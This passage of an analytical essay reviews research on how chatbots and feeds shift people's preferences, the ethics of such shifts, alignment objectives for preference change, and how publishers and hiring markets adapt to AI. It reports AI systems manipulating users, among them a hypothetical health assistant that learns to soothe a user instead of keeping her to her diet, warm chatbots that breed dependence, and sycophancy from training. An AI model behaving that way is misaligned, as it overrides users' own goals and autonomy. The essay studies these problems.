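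Much of the change seems to have been in beliefs. Before the conversation, people expected strangers to be more judgemental than AI. Those who then talked to a stranger rated strangers 1.23 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points. Someone who wants a kind listener who won't judge her can therefore choose a different listener even though her preferences haven't changed.

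Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen an AI. In an automated check, the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people reacted to them.

These results have clear limits. The human alternative was a stranger, not a friend or a therapist. Participants answered right after the conversation or, in the month-long trial, on the last day, so neither design shows how long a shift lasts. Both also relied on what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues did not check whether anyone later called friends less often.

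Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report other outcomes of the same month-long trial, so their findings are not independent evidence. Participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who used it for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The researchers did not assign how long each person used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more.

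### Wanting more while liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. The trait here was relationship-seeking, which includes making jokes, expressing feelings, talking about oneself and showing interest in the user. A multiplier, λ, set its strength from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

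In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, which usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Participants did not rate the warm versions as significantly more helpful. A company that compared the two in a single session would therefore overestimate how much its users would like the warm one a month later.

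People's desire for the AI's company did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold version, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, they also had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. Their sense that the AI understood them declined. The warm version had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health compared with the cold one.

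The effects peaked at moderate warmth (λ of about 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28. If so, making such a model somewhat warmer would have brought it closer to the level that produced the most attachment.

The researchers' one measure of behaviour was whether participants chose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, so the warm versions as a group did not differ significantly from the cold ones.

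In Kirk and colleagues' classification, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. If wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, a quarter of people would show that pattern, so the figure means little by itself. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one, and one more in every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional topics.

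The separate single-conversation trial is one of the few to measure effects after a delay. One conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. Kirk and colleagues compared warm AI with cold AI, while Shi and colleagues compared AI with people, so the two results do not conflict. But the result after a month is a reason to doubt that the large differences after five minutes would last without further conversations.

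The two month-long trials share one finding, that people who discussed personal or emotional matters became more interested in AI companionship than people who discussed other subjects. The trials differed in their models, questions and participants' countries, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Stable habits and claims of addiction

Chat logs from everyday use give less cause for concern. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed very little. For example, their messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, while the change across all users was about three times as large. Most of that larger change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

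This is a reason for caution about any trend in chat logs that doesn't track the same people over time, such as the rise in risky conversations with Claude during 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat, the collection researchers used to look for lock-in, has far more expert users than an ordinary chatbot. This further weakens the evidence on lock-in.

Their study does not contradict the trials, however, because it measured habits, namely what people used Copilot for and how they wrote to it. Someone could ask for the same kinds of help in September as in April and still have become less inclined to ring a friend. Also, most Copilot users in 2024 were looking things up, and people in the ChatGPT trial who kept to non-personal subjects didn't change much either.

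The evidence on addiction is weaker than the evidence on preference. According to UBC News, researchers compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. One poster described chest pain when not chatting. Among people who had formed emotional attachments, building offline relationships helped most to reduce dependence. These accounts suggest that some people are in real distress, but addiction to AI is not a clinical diagnosis, and senior author Dongwook Yoon acknowledges that some researchers deny it is a real issue.

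The trials give the doubters some support. After a week of daily use, participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Kirk and colleagues note that a stronger dose of an addictive drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off. They think a milder problem is more likely for most people, which is that they spend time on conversations that do no lasting good instead of on things that would.

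A trial of volunteers from the general population who use the system for a few minutes a day is poorly suited to finding the people most at risk, and could miss a severe effect on one user in a thousand.

The table sets the main results side by side. The Copilot study is the only one without random assignment.

| Study | Duration | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Polarisation, knowledge and other attitudes | None significant |
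| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues: 70% less untrustworthy content | Several months | Attitudes and beliefs | None measurable |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more hostile posts on X | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 | +2.1 with fewer, −2.5 with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm switched on | About 7 weeks | Political opinions; accounts followed | 5 to 7 points more conservative on three questions; +3.7 points following conservative accounts |
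| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm switched off | About 7 weeks | The same | None significant |
| Shi and colleagues: personal rather than non-personal talks with ChatGPT | 28 days | Stated choice of partner for personal issues | +12.8 points for AI, −8.8 for a person |
| Shi and colleagues: talk with an AI rather than a stranger | 5 minutes | Stated choice for next time | 70.1% chose AI, against 45.5% |
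| Kirk and colleagues: warm rather than cold chatbot | 4 weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship, 0–100 | +5.8 |
| Kirk and colleagues: warm rather than cold chatbot | 1 conversation, measured a month later | The same | None significant |
| Hicke and Tomlinson: ordinary use of Copilot | 6 months | Habits of use in chat logs | Very small changes |

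## When a change in someone's preferences is objectionable

The month-long ChatGPT trial suggests that personal conversations with a chatbot make people more willing to confide in one, but it doesn't show whether that change is objectionable. Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want, and a literature teacher who leaves pupils' tastes unchanged has done a poor job. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

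Objecting to a change in someone's preferences requires some standard for telling good changes from bad ones. A change might be acceptable because the person approved of it beforehand, because she approves of it afterwards, because she would have changed in much the same way anyway, or because the process was fair. Four cases show where these standards conflict.

- Ruth uses an AI language tutor to learn Spanish for a holiday. The lessons include short poems, and a year later she reads poetry most evenings.
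- Alice asks a health assistant to keep her off fast food, even if she later begs for it. Its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than holding her to a diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.
- Sam moves to a new city and talks every night to a companion app, which is never tired or busy. After a year his friends seem tiresome by comparison, and he rarely rings them.
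- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never starts. An AI assistant could get him writing. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

The cases of Alice and Derek come from Carroll and colleagues, who adapted Derek's from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most people would probably welcome Ruth's change and object to Alice's and Sam's, but they would probably disagree about Derek's. None of the standards matches this pattern exactly.

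| Standard | Ruth | Alice | Sam | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval beforehand | Unclear | Objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable |
| Approval afterwards | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| Close to how they would have changed anyway | Objectionable | Depends on her willpower | Depends on his other company | Objectionable |
| Fair process | Acceptable | Objectionable | Depends on the app's design | Acceptable if the encouragement is open |

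### Approval beforehand

Asking for approval at the start protects Alice and Sam, who would both have been dismayed to see where they were heading. It works less well for Ruth, who in January had no opinion of Spanish poetry and might have guessed that it would bore her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as whether to have a child, lead to experiences a person cannot fully imagine beforehand and change what she cares about. Her present preferences are therefore a poor basis for the choice. Ruth's case is a mild example, since she could not have known what loving poetry would be like for her.

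The standard can also trap people in their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that uses its first sessions with a user, Charlie, to learn what he wants, and then maximises that. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them on his own.

Relying on Derek's approval beforehand would make him miserable. Parfit stressed that a young man may want to become a poet whether or not he will still want it later. A system that served only this early wish would keep pushing Derek to write, even though in Carroll and colleagues' version he would rate every step of that life at −10.

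In a better version, people approve a kind of change without knowing its result, though few products ask for such approval. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what we prefer from preferences about how our preferences form. In January, Ruth could sensibly have said that she was happy for a tutor to broaden her tastes but did not want an app to make her dependent on it.

### Approval afterwards

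Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Ruth's tutor passes this test easily, but so do Alice's assistant and Sam's companion. A system that changes someone thoroughly enough also produces the approval that is supposed to justify the change. Some of Claude's users illustrate this risk. They had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but still rated their conversations above average.

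The political theorist Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it forms this way, when someone unconsciously adjusts what they want to what they can get. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, as when a failed pianist sets out to learn to enjoy teaching. Alice's new contentment is closer to the fox's than to the pianist's, because she never decided to care less about her health.

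In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is weak evidence that people are living well, and proposed judging people's lives by a list of capabilities everyone should have, including bodily health and relationships with others. By that standard, Alice's contentment does not make up for her poor health, and Sam has lost something even if he does not miss it.

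The list of what a good life includes gives plausible answers here, but only because somebody has already decided what belongs on it. Adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances is not always a mistake. A footballer who comes to love chess after an injury has adjusted his preferences to what is available to him, and he may be no worse off for it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that Paul and Sunstein's test fails when the nudge itself has manipulated people into approving of it. He suggests requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. That requirement would rule out Alice's assistant and Sam's companion. It would allow Ruth's tutor only if having no opinion in January counts as approval.

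### Weighing one self against another

If a person's present and future selves disagree, someone has to decide how much each counts. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, explains the difficulty by starting with the decision to take an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and how much the person values staying dry. But when a choice will change a person's values, it is unclear whether to use their current values or those they will have when the effects arrive.

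In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average of the selves' values:

value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Suppose Alice rates a year of fast food at −10 at the start and +6 at the end. If both ratings get equal weight, the average is −2, and the assistant should hold her to her diet. If the later rating gets three-quarters of the weight, the average is +2, and the assistant should order her fast food. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a clear way to choose them, and they warn that someone who reassessed them at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

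Adding up scores from different selves can also favor a change that none of them wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she gives everything higher ratings, and these two become 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, influencing her every time scores 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 points, while leaving her alone scores 15.

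### Closeness to how the person would have changed anyway

We can avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by comparing her with how she would have been without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed that recommender designers list some "safe shifts", changes they have reason to trust, and treat large departures from them as a warning. Ideally, the baseline would be how a person's tastes would develop if she could take in everything on offer and choose for herself. Nobody can observe that, so they used how tastes would develop under a feed of random items instead.

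This is a sensible warning, but it gives odd results as a standard for what is objectionable. Ruth would never have opened a book of poems without her tutor, so her new love of poetry counts as a large departure. Alice asked for an assistant because she knew she would weaken on her diet. But if she would have abandoned it by March anyway, as many people do, then the assistant counts as having hardly changed her if it talks her out of it in February.

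### Manipulation and fair process

On a fourth approach, whether a change is objectionable depends on how a person came to have her new tastes, not on what those tastes are. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, while coercion takes away her acceptable options. Manipulation, which need not involve lying, is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in her thinking or emotions to steer her towards the manipulator's ends.

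One example is a message that Uber's app sent to drivers who were about to stop work, telling them they were only $10 short of earning $330. The figure could be accurate, but the target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's well-known attachment to goals to keep them driving.

Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and the Uber message shows why. The driver can read it and may even know the trick. Character.AI's emotional message to people who try to delete their accounts is also fully visible. Both messages seem wrong because they work without giving the person a good reason to comply.

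*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". That sounds like something a person does on purpose, which makes the definition hard to apply to a trained system. Nobody told Alice's assistant to soothe her, and it may have no purposes at all. But its influence harms her ability to make decisions she can recognise as her own just as much as if a fast-food company had planned it. For deployed systems, it therefore makes more sense to ask how the influence works than who intended it.

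*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, by the researcher Nora Ammann, adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes in people's values, just as they should not cause illegitimate ones. Together, these requirements rule out both Charlie's chatbot and Alice's assistant. Ammann provisionally judges legitimacy by how far the person directs the process of change and can slow, stop or reverse it.

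Ruth chose the lessons, understood what the poems were and could have skipped them, so her change passes. Alice's fails because she did not know that the assistant had stopped trying to help her diet. Sam's depends on how the app behaves. He has a complaint if it plays on his loneliness when he tries to log off, but he may have none if it is honest, pleasant and easy to leave, although he ends up with fewer friends either way. Because a fair process can have a bad result, people who find Sam's year troubling in both versions need a further standard, such as Nussbaum's.

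### Eight objectives and how each fails

To train a system, a developer has to turn an intuition about fairness into an objective. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives. Each specifies which version of a person judges what the system does, and the last column shows what each objective would mean for Derek.

| Objective | What it evaluates | How it fails | Effect on Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
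| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person judges it at that moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Everything, as the person judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives the most licence to influence | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | Everything, as the person judged it at the start | Locks in early preferences and can make the later person miserable | Pushes him to write |
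| Natural shifts reward | Everything, as judged by the person who would have developed without the system | Cannot help people improve on that path, and can still reward influence | Pushes him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but only for strategies that leave the person's development unchanged | Often leaves the system almost nothing to do | Leaves him alone |
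| Myopic reward | Only the next response, as the person judges it now | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | Everything, as judged by one chosen version of the person, such as a fully informed one | Somebody has to choose the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Only strategies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction | Leaves him alone |

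Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward in that people rate an answer after it has affected them, which may help explain sycophancy.

Initial reward corresponds to whether the person approves of the change beforehand, and final reward to whether they approve afterwards. Two of the eight objectives, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward, depend on how close the change is to how the person would have changed anyway. None of the eight directly represents whether the process of change was fair, and another of the paper's examples shows why that matters.

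Many people would approve of an AI personal trainer that nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired, but would be appalled by a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues gave these two examples the same mathematical structure. Diana does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. In both examples, the person dislikes the influence before being changed by it and welcomes it afterward.

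An objective that depends only on the structure has to treat Diana and Bob alike, so if those intuitions are right, it gets one of them wrong. The numbers don't include the facts that separate the two cases, such as whether the system relied on falsehoods. Designers could add those facts for two simple examples, but a feed makes thousands of such choices, about hobbies, holidays and politics, and nobody can write down the relevant facts for each.

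### Why unambiguous desirability can permit nothing but inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between a person's selves. Its main condition, unambiguous desirability, requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here π is the system's strategy, θ is a cognitive state the person could be in, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as someone in that state would judge it. Every possible version of the person must consider the strategy at least as good as having no system. Among the strategies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another.

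This works well when the selves agree about what is worst. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but both think either career is better than staying undecided. A system may therefore encourage Taylor toward either career.

Bob's selves have no such common ground. His original self rates any exposure to conspiracy theories far below inaction, so a strategy that includes even one exposure fails. This is the right result for Bob, but the same calculation also rules out nudges from Diana's trainer.

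Alice fares worst because two versions of her can object. Her original self vetoes any strategy that talks her out of her diet, but the contented Alice, who would rather have the burger, could veto a strategy that keeps her on it. If both object strongly enough, the assistant can't do anything for her, even though she asked for help.

The contented Alice would exist only if the assistant produced her. The condition gives a veto to every version of a person that some strategy could produce, including versions that only manipulation could create. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more vetoes it faces. Inaction always passes, because no version of the person can rate inaction as worse than inaction.

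Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest that if only inaction meets the condition, designers should ask whether to build the system. This is good advice for a feed that spreads conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* objects that following the condition would often mean doing nothing in practice, and that influence is natural and unavoidable. The objection seems right for systems that people use because they want to change.

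### Limiting how far and how fast preferences move

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, would allow influence within limits. At each step t, it measures the gap Δ(t) between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline. A strategy is acceptable if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences move.

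One unintended effect of these formulas is that the budget restricts lasting changes the most, including most of what a good teacher achieves. Suppose the budget is 20, δ is 3, and each step is a week. If Ruth's interest in poetry settles 2 points above her baseline in the first week, she uses 2 points of the budget every week and exceeds it in the eleventh. A feed that raises someone's interest in a conspiracy theory by 3 points for five weeks and then drops the subject uses only 15.

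The second limit also does not quite control speed, as Kanwal and Tran intend. It caps the distance from the baseline at each step, so a person could swing from 3 points above it to 3 points below it in a single week. To limit speed, designers would need to cap the change in this gap from one week to the next. They would also need to measure the gap for each person, because an average across everyone could show no change even if a recommender pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users equally far right.

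Neither limit distinguishes a good direction of change from a bad one. For that, Kanwal and Tran rely mainly on four further constraints. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should still endorse the result at the end. It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Alice's assistant would violate the constraint on factual errors if it soothed her by playing down the risks of her diet.

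The hardest choice is the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it could be a human tutor instead of no tutor. Ruth's change would then count as small if a good Spanish teacher would also have got her reading poems. But this depends on the teacher being good, and a dull one would give a different baseline and verdict. For Sam, how good his companion looks would depend on whether the comparison is with a year alone in a strange city, a year with a less engaging app or a year in which he joined a choir.

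Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because staying close to that path would preserve the harm. Designers therefore have to decide how a person ought to develop, which the budget does not specify, before they can measure how far a system has moved her.

### Whether preferences are the right target

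Some researchers think these difficulties come from asking AI systems to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind them, and that some values may be impossible to rank on one scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

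If Alice's dietician stopped mentioning vegetables and found that Alice was happier, she would not think she had done her job. Her duties are to remind Alice of the plan, listen if Alice wants to change it, and be honest about the consequences. She can do this without deciding which of Alice's preferences are truer.

It helps less with Sam, because there are no settled standards for an artificial friend. If the standard is that of a good human friend, the app should encourage him to call other people, which may be bad for business. Preferences also still matter when there are standards. The dietician has to decide what to do if Alice, fully informed, says she would rather enjoy her food. And feeds and chatbots may already have influenced the preferences of the people who negotiate the standards.

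### Whether limits on influence are paternalistic

Liberals have long objected to this line of thought. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with his choices. Sam is an adult who likes his evenings. A regulator who tells him that his preference for the app is not really his own overrides his judgement about his life, which is close to what critics accuse the app of doing.

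The objection is strongest against standards that judge the outcome, such as Nussbaum's list or a limit on how attached Sam may become to a companion. It is weaker against rules about process. For example, a ban on messages that exploit his loneliness restricts the company but leaves Sam as free as before to spend his evenings as he likes. A company also can't avoid influencing its users by declining to intervene, since any feed has to put something at the top.

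Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler try to meet the objection with "libertarian paternalism". As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, influence is ethical if it avoids coercion and material incentives and guides people towards their own goals without changing those goals. This protects Alice, whose goal was to eat well. Strictly applied, though, it would forbid a tutor to give Ruth a love of poetry, because she had only wanted to order dinner in Spanish. A liberal could reasonably drop the ban on changing goals and ask only that Ruth be able to see what the tutor is doing and refuse it.

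How strict the rules should be may also depend on what is at stake. Susser and colleagues suggest that people might tolerate some outside influence on what they buy but want much less influence on how they vote, because a democracy depends on citizens making up their own minds.

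## How institutions adapt to AI systems

Institutions have adapted to AI systems without being told to. Some produce whatever a system ranks highly. Some have lost a way of judging people that worked only because writing took effort. For others, a competitor's software has made it expensive to carry on as before. All of these changes have precedents from before AI, so it is often hard to say how much is new.

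### Two news sites in one feed

Suppose two news sites compete for the same readers in Ruth's feed, and each can write restrained headlines or clickbait. The table shows what one site earns.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival uses clickbait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 5 | 2 |
| Clickbait | 7 | 3 |

A site earns more with clickbait whether its rival avoids it (7 instead of 5) or uses it (3 instead of 2). Both sites therefore use it and earn 3, although each would earn 5 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

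If the feed's owner demotes clickbait so that it earns 3 less, the bottom row becomes 4 and 0, and restraint earns more whatever the rival does. The cut has to exceed 2 for restraint to always be the better choice. With a cut of 1.5, for example, the row becomes 5.5 and 1.5, so clickbait still earns more for a site whose rival is restrained, and one of the two sites will probably keep using it. The feed's owner can impose a large enough cut, sometimes by editing a single number, but neither site can.

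### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

The owner can also unintentionally change incentives in the opposite direction. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research suggested that passive scrolling was bad for people. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the company had also worried about a fall in comments and posts. Facebook's internal scoring gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30.

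Posts that start arguments draw a lot of comments. According to the Wall Street Journal, BuzzFeed's head, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying". It drew about 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while the site's videos about animals and self-care struggled to attract viewers. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

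According to an internal Facebook report from 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that a change to the platform had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform, and some that had turned to negative posts worried about the effect on democracy.

These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. There is also no comparison group to show what the parties would have posted without the ranking change. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and negative campaigning is much older still. But that does not explain why a party would date its own shift to a ranking change. Most plausibly, Facebook made negative campaigning more rewarding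 than it had been.

As a remedy, Facebook had cut the weight of an "angry" reaction from five likes to zero by September 2020. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity on the platform did not fall. The reports do not cover whether publishers changed what they wrote in response.

### Publishers and AI search

Search engines such as Google used publishers' pages to answer queries and sent publishers readers in return. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, warned that language models would weaken this exchange, because a summary above the links gives people less reason to click on one. Google now shows such summaries, called AI Overviews, and offers a conversational search called AI Mode.

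Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, reported a drop of about 37 per cent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

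Some of the more dramatic figures measure click-through rates rather than traffic. DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, 2026). A click-through rate is clicks divided by the number of times a link appears, so it can fall sharply while readership holds steady. One site owned by the publisher Candr Media had half the click-through rate of a year earlier, but its clicks had "held up reasonably well" because its links were appearing far more often (Digiday, *Media Briefing*).

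Chartbeat's figure is the better evidence because it counts referrals and covers many publishers. But it doesn't distinguish referrals lost to Google's summaries from those lost because people asked a chatbot instead of searching. The smaller fall in the previous year doesn't show that the decline began without AI, since Google was already showing the summaries by then.

Many publishers are now trying "generative engine optimisation", which means writing and arranging pages so that AI systems will cite them, but experts told Abu-Fadel that nobody has a reliable method. Even successful efforts may not bring many readers. Search Engine Journal's *Core Update, ChatGPT Business Hub & AI Mode's New Model* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mentioned the journal's website 353,356 times in four weeks and produced 2,663 clicks, or about one click for every 133 mentions.

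A publisher can refuse to let Google's AI features use its work, but if it withdraws alone, the summary will probably draw on its rivals. One head of search at a news publisher told Digiday, "I'd rather be there than not." The British regulator has ordered Google to release data on how many clicks its AI features send, which lets publishers estimate what they would lose by leaving, but the first release left out which queries produced the clicks.

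Digiday's *Inside the post-Google playbook* describes other responses by publishers. Axios lets subscribers query its articles through their own AI tools. The Verge has reorganised its audience team around specialists in areas such as newsletters, and the team has grown over two years without layoffs. *Time* started showing ads to AI agents that visit its pages, to try to influence what the agents recommend. The search company Perplexity stopped those ads from affecting its index less than two weeks after Digiday first reported on them.

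Publishers' financial results vary more than their traffic. TheWrap's *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?* reports that People Inc., which publishes *People* and Allrecipes, had 26 per cent fewer visits to its main websites in the third quarter of 2026 but earned 4 per cent more in commissions from shopping links. At Future, the publisher of TechRadar, visits fell by only 15 per cent in the first half of its financial year, but commissions from shopping links fell by 24 per cent. Advertisers have started to adapt too. Spending on fixed fees grew by 49 per cent in a year on the American network of Awin, which connects advertisers with publishers. A publisher receives a fixed fee even if the shopper reads its advice in a chatbot's answer and never clicks.

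So some publishers are coping well as businesses. But commissions and fixed fees pay for reviews of products like headphones and mattresses, and a report on a council meeting has no product to sell. The regional editor would have to rely on subscriptions or on a source of income nobody has tried yet.

### A letter that costs too little

Institutions also use writing to judge people. A careful job application is itself evidence that the candidate is suited to the job and interested in it, because a less suited or less interested candidate would have found it harder to write. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973, using education as his example.

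Suppose a good application letter costs able candidates 1 in time and effort and costs everyone else 4, and that a candidate whom employers believe to be able earns 3 more. Able candidates gain 3 − 1 = 2 by writing one. The others would lose 1, so they don't bother, and employers can safely treat a good letter as a sign of ability. The signal works as long as

cost to able candidates < reward < cost to others

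If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, everyone gains 2.9 by sending a good letter, so everyone sends one. Employers can then no longer use letters to tell applicants apart, and they stop paying extra for good ones. Lower costs alone do not destroy the signal. If AI had cut the costs to 0.5 and 3.5, letters would have distinguished applicants as well as before.

Able candidates lose from the change. If half of all candidates are able, employers who can't tell them apart might pay everyone half the premium, 1.5. Able candidates then get 1.4 instead of 2, and the others get 1.4 instead of 0. Candidates as a group are better off, because the able ones used to spend effort on letters that only served to set them apart. Society loses because employers hire the wrong people, which the example leaves out.

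### What happened on a hiring platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, giving double weight to signs that the writer had read and understood the job description.

Before ChatGPT, the score was informative even though freelancers spent less than two minutes on the average proposal. Those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job once hired. The highest-scoring proposals won work almost four times as often as the average one.

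After March 2024, the average proposal score was 7.5, up from 5.2, and employers gave scores much less weight. Scoring one standard deviation higher had once helped a freelancer as much as bidding $26 less, but now it helped only as much as bidding $15 less. The drop per point was even larger, because scores had also become more spread out. An extra point was worth an estimated $9.20 before and $3.30 afterwards. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores went with less effort, and a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would finish the job.

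Employers responded by giving more weight to reputation. The value they placed on a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from about $28 to about $46. This was sensible, but reputation is probably not a very good substitute for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a freelancer explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. Newcomers also have no reviews to show employers.

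A simulation based on the older data isolated the effect of losing the signal by modelling a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from proposals. Employers hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often once price counted for more. Wages fell by 5 per cent, which very slightly more than offset employers' losses from worse hires. The combined benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1 per cent. These results are simulated rather than observed changes in hiring, and they cover only one of several effects of AI.

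Before AI, freelancers already sent the same text to many employers, so Galdin and Silbert gave no credit for tailoring to proposals almost identical to another by the same person. But employers could often recognise a form letter. AI made this kind of mass application faster, and it also created a new problem by removing the visible difference between a copied application and a considered one.

### More papers for the same reviewers

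*Science* published a study of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, the study found that complex writing used to go with a higher chance of publication, but goes with a lower chance in papers written with a language model's help. Researchers who used language models also posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers.

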